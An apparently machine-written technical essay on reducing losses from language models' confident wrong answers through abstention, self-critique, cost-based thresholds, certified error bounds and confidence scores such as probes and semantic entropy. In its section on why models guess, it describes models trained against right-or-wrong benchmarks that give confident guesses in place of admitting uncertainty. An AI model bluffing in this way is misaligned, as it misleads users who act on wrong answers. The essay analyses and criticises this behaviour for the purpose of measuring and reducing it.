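# Abstention and self-critique as ways to reduce decision loss from confident language-model errors

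## Why confident errors are costly and what abstention and self-critique do about them

Abstention and self-critique are two ways to reduce the harm from a language model's confident wrong answers. A model abstains when it gives no answer, whether or not a person or another system then handles the case. It critiques itself when it reviews its own answer and judges whether that answer is right. Both methods are meant to catch a mistake before someone acts on it.

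Suppose a building manager asks a chatbot for the load limit of an old lift. If the chatbot gives a figure that is too high, the manager prints it on the sign in the cabin and people overload the lift. If it abstains, the manager loses a quarter of an hour ringing the maintenance firm. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a wrong lift capacity as an example of an error that does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

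### Decision loss

To compare systems that make both kinds of trade, one needs a single scale. Decision loss is the average cost per case of what a system does. If right answers cost nothing, it is

decision loss = P(wrong and answered) × cost of a wrong answer + P(abstained) × cost of abstaining

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions from building managers, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20. If each abstention has a loss of 1 (the phone call) and each wrong answer a loss of 10, the average loss per question is 0.20 × 10 + 0.20 × 1 = 2.2. A system that never answered would have an average loss of 1, so the managers would be better off without the assistant, even though three out of four of its answers are right. If a wrong answer has a loss of only 3, the average falls to 0.8 and the assistant is worth having. The model is the same in both cases,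 but the smaller loss from a wrong answer lowers the break-even confidence, which is the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected loss.

The formula penalizes all wrong answers equally, which is a simplification. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its framework also does not distinguish large errors from small ones.

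### Withholding the right answers to withhold

Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, here 80%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 20 out of 80, or 25%.

Now suppose the operator tries to reduce errors by withholding about half of the answers at random. On average, 40 answers remain, 30 right and 10 wrong. The number of errors has halved, but selective risk is still 25% because the operator withheld the same share of right answers as wrong ones. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore criticize the common practice of reporting a hallucination rate alone, since random withholding lowers that rate without improving any decision.

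Decision loss is a more reliable measure, but it also needs careful reading. When a wrong answer has a loss of 10, withholding answers by coin flip lowers the system's loss from 2.2 to 1.6, but only by moving it towards never answering, which has a loss of 1. When a wrong answer has a loss of 3, the coin flip raises the system's loss from 0.8 to 0.9. Random withholding always gives a loss on the straight line between those of the original system and one that never answers, so it can't beat the better of the two.

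To do better, the operator needs a confidence score, meaning any number that can be used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. Suppose the operator withholds the 40 answers with the lowest scores, and these include 18 of the 20 errors. The 40 answers that remain contain 2 errors. Selective risk falls to 5%, and the loss (with wrong answers at 10) falls to 0.8, which is lower than for either the original system or never answering. However, the operator also withholds 22 right answers and loses their value.

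The coin and the score both left 40 answers, which makes this a comparison at matched coverage. Without it, comparisons of abstention mislead easily. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, the second to 8%. The second gives right answers to 72%, the first to just under 5%. Neither pair of figures shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident twentieth. (Which of the two to deploy is a separate question, and there the prices decide: the second has the lower loss until a wrong answer costs about 9.4 times as much as an abstention.)

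A good confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination, which are fairly independent. Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the observed share of right answers. Kalai and colleagues use an analogy from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

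A model that attaches "75%" to every answer and is right 75% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its score is no more use than the coin for deciding which answers to withhold. If a model instead attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, it has perfect discrimination and very poor calibration, but an operator with some labelled cases could set a very good cut-off between the two scores. A confident error is a wrong answer that scores high enough for the system to give it, like the 2 errors that survived among the 40 answers above. Any threshold that removes these errors also removes right answers that score just as high.

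### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace confident errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, a person's name does not predict their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date often enough can only produce a plausible one.

The proof turns the text generator into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. The classifier is tested on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on this mixture, up to correction terms that are small when the model has a weak form of calibration and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this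 means that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They award one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. Even a random birthday has one chance in 365. This grading assigns the same decision loss to abstaining as to a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that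 contains a made-up claim.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives an example in which accuracy and decision loss rank two models differently. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini is slightly more accurate, its decision loss is higher whenever a wrong answer causes more than about 1.04 times the loss of an abstention, which is the case in nearly any use one can think of.

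The argument about grading shows what a test-taker gains by guessing. It does not prove that developers taught their models to guess by tuning them towards such scores, though that is a plausible inference. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it had the lower accuracy. We can't rely on better accuracy to solve the problem, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing is still the best response to those questions.

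### How common these errors are

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to test whether a model recalls facts and abstains when it doesn't know the answer. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. In April 2026, the company's page listed Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, and GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%.

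On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so the drop in hallucination rate from 17% to 4% does not measure progress on a fixed set of questions.

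The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it divides wrong answers by only the responses that were not fully right, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A model that refused every question would therefore score 0%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and has a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, however, is 22 out of 32, or roughly 69%. At the other end, Gemini 4 Argon is missing from the three highest net scores, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

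The same calculation applies to Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score, 54. The table compares these two models with the two from SimpleQA. It counts partial answers as abstentions and again assigns a loss of 10 to a wrong answer and 1 to an abstention.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective risk | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 7.5 |
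| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 24% | about 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 7% | about 0.8 |

Only Gemini 4 Carbon has a loss below 1, the loss of a system that never answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more answers right, but its loss exceeds Carbon's once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the penalty for abstaining. These losses would be lower in ordinary use, where most questions are easier, and rows from different tests are not comparable with each other. Still, other models show the same pattern. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues explained the scoring to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then deducted 9 points for each error, which is equivalent to the relative penalties in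 the table. All four did worse on SimpleQA than a system that always abstains.

### Two uses of self-critique

When a model judges its own answer doubtful, the system can replace the answer or withhold it. Replacement may correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so its value depends on the balance between the repair rate and the damage rate. Withholding cannot create a new error, but it leaves the question unanswered, even when the original answer was right.

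Zhang and colleagues put both effects into one line of bookkeeping:

errors after = errors before − (answers repaired − answers broken) − wrong answers withheld

Suppose the assistant for building managers starts with 20 errors. Revision fixes 6 of them but makes 4 right answers wrong, which leaves 18. If the system then withholds 10 of those 18, 8 remain. Someone who saw only the drop from 20 to 8 might think the model had corrected itself, but withholding answers accounts for 10 of the net reduction of 12. The error count also leaves out the right answers that the system withheld, so it should be reported with coverage.

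An experiment in the 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues includes both uses. Each of four models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. The check therefore removed about 37 answers per hundred questions, about 30 of them wrong. Removing the same number at random would have removed only 17 or 18 wrong answers. Selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, fell for all four models. It fell least for Claude Opus 4.5, from about 45% to about 37%. Accuracy also fell for all four, so the check would have lowered their scores on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

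When the instructions forbade abstaining, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two percentage points. This is a narrow test of revision, because the model did not write a new answer and so could not improve when both answers were wrong.

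## Setting the costs and the threshold for answering

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran withholds an answer whenever a model contradicts itself, however much or little an error would cost. It would treat a lift capacity and an acronym alike. A rule that takes the costs into account starts from *p*, the probability that the answer is right. If right answers cost nothing, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrong answer. Abstaining has the same cost whatever *p* is. The two are equal at

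break-even confidence = 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of a wrong answer)

The system should answer when its confidence is above the break-even confidence and abstain when it is below. If a wrong answer costs 10 and an abstention costs 1, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs 3 and an abstention still costs 1, the threshold falls to about 67%. If abstaining costs as much as being wrong, as it does under most benchmarks' grading, the break-even confidence is zero.

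Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, derived the rule for machines that read printed characters and could reject a smudged character instead of guessing. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and minimized the expected total. He also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. In 1970 he worked out how the rule's error and rejection rates depend on each other.

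Many evaluations use points instead of costs, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). Chow's rule gives the same threshold, because an abstention loses 1 point compared with a right answer and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ, and 1 − 1/(1 + λ) equals λ/(1 + λ). The 9-point deduction that Kalai and colleagues used therefore corresponds to a cost ratio of 10, not 9. The cost of abstaining already includes the value of the right answer that the user might have had, so an operator who added that value separately would count it twice.

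### A worked example

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. A wrong answer carries a loss of 5 and an abstention a loss of 1, so the break-even confidence is 80%. The confidence score sorts the questions into three groups: 500 that the model answers with 96% accuracy, 300 with 85% and 200 with 50%.

| Policy | Answered | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld | Selective risk | Loss per question |
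|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 165 | 0 | 16.5% | 0.825 |
| Withhold the 50% group | 800 | 65 | 100 | 8.1% | 0.525 |
| Withhold the 50% and 85% groups | 500 | 20 | 355 | 4.0% | 0.600 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 835 | none | 1.000 |

For the second policy, the loss is (65 × 5 + 200 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.525. Withholding the 85% group as well would halve selective risk but raise the loss, because removing 45 errors would lower the total loss by 225, while adding 300 abstentions would raise it by 300.

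Withholding a group reduces loss when its error rate times the cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an abstention still costs 1, the 50% group is worth withholding once a wrong answer costs more than 2, the 85% group once it costs more than about 6.7, and the 96% group once it costs more than 25. If a wrong answer costs 1.5, the best policy is to answer everything, for a loss of about 0.25. At 10, the system should answer only the top group, for a loss of 0.70, and at 30 the operator should switch the system off. If a wrong answer costs 5 and an abstention costs more than 2.5, the system should answer even the worst group.

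These ranges are wide, so rough estimates of the costs are enough. Any figure between 2 and 6.7 for a wrong answer leads to the same policy, so it doesn't matter whether the estimate is 4 or 5.

A better confidence score would lower the loss without any change to the model. Suppose the model answers 200 of the 300 questions in the middle group with 97.5% accuracy and the other 100 with 60%. A score that separated these two sets would let the system withhold only the 100 less reliable answers and those in the 50% group, and the loss would fall from 0.525 to 0.425.

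### Yes/no decisions with unequal costs

Often the system's output is a recommendation to act or not, and the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Here *p* is the probability that the event in question will happen, and not the probability that an answer is right. Acting when the event does not happen is a false positive, with cost c_FP. Failing to act when it does happen is a false negative, with cost c_FN. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP and holding back has one of *p* × c_FN, so without the option to abstain the system should act when

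*p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out of a course. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

Suppose the college can also defer the decision to a tutor, at a cost of *d*. Deferring has a lower expected cost than holding back when *p* is above *d*/c_FN, and a lower expected cost than acting when *p* is below 1 − *d*/c_FP. If the tutor costs 20, the system should defer whenever the probability is between 2% and 80%. The range starts so low because a missed dropout costs so much that even a 3% chance justifies asking the tutor. When both mistakes cost 1, the range becomes *d* to 1 − *d*, the two-class form of Chow's rule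 that appears in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020).

The range exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which requires

*d* < c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN)

For the college the limit is about 91, which is the expected cost of both acting and holding back at the 9% threshold. A tutor who costs more than this is not worth calling, because the better of those two options never has a higher expected cost than the limit.

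Deferral may also cost more when a student is about to leave, since the student waits for help. Suppose deferral costs 20 for a student who would have stayed and 200 for one who is about to leave. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for such cases. With these costs, the deferral range narrows from 2–80% to about 2–29%. Above 29%, the system should offer support immediately instead of waiting for the tutor.

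### Estimating the costs

A wrong answer has no standard cost. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends setting the costs with experts in the task. The costs may also vary from case to case, and the threshold should vary with them. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule with a separate rejection cost for each input. If a wrong lift capacity costs 100 times as much as an abstention and a wrong acronym only twice as much, the thresholds for answering are 99% and 50%.

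The cost of abstaining depends on what happens next. If a person takes over the case, it has three parts: the person's time, the delay, and the mistakes that the person makes. Let *t* be the cost of time and delay, and *e* the reviewer's error rate. Answering is then better than deferring when

*p* > 1 − *e* − *t* / (cost of a wrong answer)

In the example above, an abstention might cost 1 because time and delay cost 0.7 and the reviewer gets 6% of cases wrong, at 5 each. This gives the same threshold as before, 80%. However, if a wrong answer costs 50 instead of 5, the reviewer's errors become more expensive too. The threshold rises to 92.6%, while a calculation that kept the cost of abstaining at 1 would put it at 98%. However expensive mistakes become, the threshold never exceeds 94%, the reviewer's own accuracy, so the 96% group should never go to this reviewer. (The operator should measure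 *e* on the cases that the system actually defers, because people may find those harder as well.)

Review capacity can also run out. Suppose the reviewers can take only 100 of the 1,000 questions, when the best policy would send them 200. The system then has to answer half of the 50% group, and the loss rises from 0.525 to 0.675. One more place in the queue would save 1.5, since it replaces an expected error cost of 2.5 with a review that costs 1. The limit has the same effect as raising the cost of abstaining to 2.5. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) gives the general result for two-class problems: the best rule under a cap on abstentions is the same as the best rule at some fixed abstention cost. Its algorithm searches for that cost by repeatedly halving an interval. An operator who already has a confidence score can skip the search and defer the lowest-scoring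 10% of cases, provided none is above the break-even confidence.

If nobody can name a cost for abstaining, an operator can set a maximum selective risk and have the system answer as many cases as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this as an alternative to Chow's cost-based model. The limit still implies a relative cost for errors. In the example, a maximum of 5% would let the system answer the whole 96% group and 50 questions from the 85% group. It would withhold the rest of that group's answers, which makes sense only if a wrong answer costs at least 6.7 times as much as an abstention. Anyone who chooses a round number like 5% should check whether they agree with the cost ratio it implies.

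Making a yes/no decision from a probability requires knowing the costs of both kinds of error. When a cost is missing, Yamin and colleagues train models to report the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. They also found that small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, often acted against the probabilities they had just stated and changed those probabilities when the prompt included payoffs. With models of this size, it is probably safer to ask for the probability without mentioning the costs and use ordinary code to compare it with the threshold.

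### Choosing the threshold from labelled cases

Everything so far assumes that the score is a true probability. If it is poorly calibrated, the break-even confidence is the wrong threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

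The rule only requires knowing whether each case falls above or below the break-even confidence, so the probabilities don't have to be accurate. At a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether an answer is 88% or 96% likely to be right. An operator can therefore choose the cut-off that gives the lowest loss on a calibration set, without treating the score as a probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an older version for two-class problems, which picks two points on the ROC curve by minimizing total cost.

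To find the best cut-off, we start with all the calibration answers withheld and release them one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. With the costs above, each right answer lowers the total loss by 1, because it replaces an abstention, and each wrong answer raises it by 4, the difference between the cost of an error and that of an abstention. The best cut-off is the point where the total loss is lowest.

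Suppose there are 20 calibration answers. In order of score, the first 5 are right, the next is wrong, the next 6 are right, then 1 is wrong, 2 are right and 1 is wrong, and the last 4 are evenly mixed. Each right answer lowers the running total by 1 and each wrong answer raises it by 4, so the total goes from 0 to −5, up to −1, down to −7, up to −3, down to −5 and up to −1. It is lowest after 12 answers, so the system would answer 60% of cases. If the thirteenth answer had been right, the total would have been lowest after 15 answers and the system would answer 75% of cases, so changing one label would raise coverage by 15 percentage points.

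Even so, 20 labels can be useful. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on multiple-choice questions. The score was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer. They picked the threshold that earned the most points on 20 random questions, and it did almost as well as one chosen on half of all the questions. Thresholds chosen on 10 questions did much worse than those chosen on 20, but still beat answering everything.

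The gains from abstaining depended on the penalty for errors. With 2 points off for each error, abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions and GPT-4 Turbo from 60.0 to 65.2. With 1 point off, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3, since few of its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. Some weak models should have abstained on every question. At the higher penalty, Llama 2 7B rose from −78.5 to −6.6, still below the 0 it would have scored by never answering. These results come from old models and a narrow type of question, so the figure of 20 is best treated as a past result rather than a recommended sample size.

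The operator should keep the chosen threshold fixed and estimate its loss on separate test cases. The loss on the calibration set is too optimistic because the threshold was chosen to suit those cases, and adjusting the threshold after seeing the test results would make the test estimate too optimistic as well. No threshold can make up for a score that does not rank right answers above wrong ones.

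### From a threshold to a guarantee

A threshold that lets through 5% errors on the calibration set may let through 8% in use, simply because the calibration set is a sample. An upper confidence bound allows for this. The easiest case is a threshold that accepts *n* calibration answers, all of them right. If the true error rate were *R*, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − *R*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *R* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

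upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 100 accepted answers and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. Certifying an error rate of 1% takes about 300 accepted answers with no errors. Twenty calibration questions cannot certify an error rate below 14%, even if the model answers them all correctly.

When there are some errors, two standard formulas give an upper limit on the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/γ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate, where *n* is the number of accepted answers and γ is the permitted chance that the limit is too low. The Clopper–Pearson limit uses the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter. If 20 of 400 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%. Hoeffding's 95% limit is 11.1% and Clopper–Pearson's is about 7.2%, so an operator who wants at most 10% errors could certify this threshold only with the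 Clopper–Pearson limit.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn these limits into a method for choosing the threshold:

1. Run the model on a calibration set, attach an uncertainty score to each answer and label it right or wrong.
2. Fix a list of *K* candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate the upper limit with γ = δ/*K*. Here δ is the permitted chance that the whole procedure fails, for example 5%.
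4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose limit is at or below the target error rate. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

Dividing δ by *K* corrects for searching through many thresholds, which makes it more likely that at least one limit is too low by chance. Each limit is too low with a probability of at most δ/*K*, so the probability that any of the *K* limits is too low is at most δ. If none is too low, the chosen threshold meets the target. The division also makes the test stricter. With 100 candidates, the Clopper–Pearson limit for 20 errors in 400 rises from 7.2% to just under 10%.

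The guarantee in Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they print for their implementation. The algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and uses δ each time instead of δ/*K*. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which needs no division because it tests the candidates in a set order. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and the printed algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes.

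They tested the method on seven small or older models, with 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. The score measured how much the meaning varied across ten sampled responses to the same question. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of questions wrong when it answered them all. With a 10% target and the Clopper–Pearson limit, it answered 86.5% of questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 66.1% and got 4.4% of those wrong. Vicuna-13B, an older model with a base error rate of 34.7%, could answer only 13.2% of questions at the 10% target.

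With a target error rate of 5%, Vicuna-13B had no valid threshold in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, its error rate averaged 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts "no threshold" as a success and so allows error rates above the target in the few splits that have a threshold. Still, an operator whose model only just passes should be wary of the result.

The guarantee also covers only what the labels count as an error. On TriviaQA, where models write free answers, Dong and Shinnou marked an answer right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. A certificate based on these labels limits how often the answers score below 0.6, and a wrong date in an otherwise identical sentence might well pass.

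### Guarantees for groups

A limit on the overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the 1,000-question example, the best policy has a selective risk of 8.1%, which would satisfy a 10% target, but the error rate is 4% in one group and 15% in the other. If the second group were, say, all the questions in Portuguese, their answers would be wrong much more often than the certified limit of 10%.

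In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) give each group of questions its own threshold and certificate. The groups form a tree, for example all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within a subject. A question goes first to the smallest group it belongs to. If its score does not pass that group's threshold, or the group has too few labelled cases to set one, the question moves up to the next group. The system abstains if no group accepts the question. Each certificate uses δ divided by the number of groups, so that all the certificates hold at once. The method calibrates the larger groups' thresholds only on questions that the smaller groups did not accept, because those questions are harder than average and a threshold based on the whole group would be too lenient.

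The drawback is a large drop in coverage. Salem and colleagues compared the tree with a single threshold on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, over 500 random splits. They set a target error rate of 10% and counted a violation whenever the measured error rate on the test half exceeded it.

| Model | Answered, single threshold | Answered, tree | Error rate, single threshold | Error rate, tree | Violations, single threshold | Violations, tree |
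|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold should have failed in at most 5% of splits but failed in 9–11%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. It is also likely because they tested 100 candidate thresholds without the division by *K*. When they halved the permitted chance of failure, violations for Qwen3-4B fell from 11% to 5.4%. They note that zero violations in 500 splits is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/500, or 0.6%. That limit applies to new splits of the same 1,172 questions, not to new questions.

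The tree is also far more cautious than the operator asked for, with error rates of about 2% against a target of 10%. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. For Qwen3-4B, with a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, the loss is about 0.45 with the single threshold and 0.57 with the tree. The tree has the lower loss only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 7.3 times the penalty for an abstention. An operator might still want the tree for fairness between groups, but should know that it can increase the loss. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, these models could answer almost no questions at the same target.

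### When the incoming cases change

These guarantees all assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration set, and that the model, the prompt and the sampling settings stay the same. Suppose the mix in the 1,000-question example changes to 200 questions in the 96% group, 300 in the 85% group and 500 in the 50% group. The system still withholds only the last group, and its accuracy in each group is unchanged. But it now gets 53 of its 500 answers wrong, so selective risk rises from 8.1% to 10.6% and exceeds a 10% target.

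The cost-based threshold is less fragile here because the break-even confidence depends on the costs, not on the mix. Withholding the 50% group is therefore still the best policy, although the loss rises to 0.765. An operator who knows roughly what the new mix will be can forecast the loss before deployment by replacing the class frequencies in the test data with those expected in use, as Ferrer shows.

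Salem and colleagues ran a similar test with real models. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested on a mix that was half hard and one-sixth easy. A single threshold missed the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced this to 0%, 0% and 11%. The test was partly biased against a single threshold on the model's confidence score, because they had used that same score to define difficulty. When they used another model's scores to define it, the single threshold still missed the target in 31–39% of trials.

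Thresholds for each group therefore help when the proportions of known groups change, but not when the cases within a group become harder or the same score starts to mean something else. Changing the prompt can change what a score means. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, where its error rate was 7.3%, and then asked it to reason step by step. With the old threshold, its error rate rose to 20.3%, more than twice the target. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt in a formal style did almost no damage, but it would be hard to tell in advance which changes are harmless.

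The remedy is to label new cases and calibrate again. Labeling mistakes also affect the threshold. When the researchers flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen3-4B answered only 8.5% of questions instead of 85%, because most of the flips turned right answers into apparent errors. If the grader were too lenient, calibration would instead certify a threshold that lets too many errors through.

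The number of new labels needed depends on the target error rate. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC and recalibrated on ARC questions alone, 25 labels were too few to certify a 10% error rate, as expected from the 3/*n* rule. The system answered 28% of questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500, the last being about as many as when it was calibrated on ARC from the start.

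## Testing whether a confidence score can find the errors

New labels can correct a threshold only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones, so the operator should test that first. Scores usually come from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, or a probe on the model's activations.

### How to compute the scores

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence score can be the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, it can be the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean (so that length doesn't count against the answer), or the lowest one. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, these methods give 0.36, 0.71 and 0.5. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model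 has already calculated the probabilities, but the operator needs access to them, which some commercial services do not offer. The score also depends on wording. If a model is equally likely to write "630 kg" and "630 kilograms", each version gets only half of the probability.

Stated confidence needs only a prompt and a few extra tokens, so it works with any model. The model can give a number or choose from a list of phrases. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the confidence scale.

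To measure agreement, the operator asks the same question several times with random sampling and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. This also needs only text, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer. Suppose a model gives a lift's load limit as "630 kg" four times, "630 kilograms" three times, "1,000 kg" twice and "450 kg" once. The most common string has a share of 40%, but the most common meaning has 70%. Semantic entropy uses the whole distribution of meanings. If *f* is the share of samples in each group and *K* the number of samples, then

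entropy = −Σ *f* × ln *f*, and confidence = 1 − entropy / ln *K*

For the lift, the entropy is 0.80 and the confidence is 0.65. Numbers and option letters are easy to group, but grouping free-text answers usually requires another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, build one as follows:

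1. Run the model on labelled examples and save the activations for each answer.
2. Average the activations over the answer's tokens, either at one layer or at every layer with a compression step that keeps 10 or 20 numbers per layer.
3. Train a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.
4. Use the forest's probability as the score for new answers.

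A probe needs labels and access to the model's internals, but it takes very little time to run. With Qwen3-30B, generating an answer took about 16 seconds and running the probe took 0.00007 seconds. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to withhold answers in a financial company's customer-support system. Reading only the 16th layer of Llama 3.1 8B saved time there without reducing accuracy.

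Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is right and use the probability of "yes", which is a form of self-critique.

### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose a model answers 48 out of 100 questions correctly and states 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 52 percentage points. An operator with labelled cases can replace every 100% with 48%, which removes the calibration error but leaves every answer with the same score. The table compares these two scores with one that gives 75% to right answers and 25% to wrong ones. For a loss of 5 from a wrong answer and 1 from an abstention, the break-even confidence is 80%.

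| Score | Calibration error | AUROC | Loss with the threshold at 80% | Lowest loss with any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 52 points | 0.5 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| 48% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% if right, 25% if wrong | 25 points | 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

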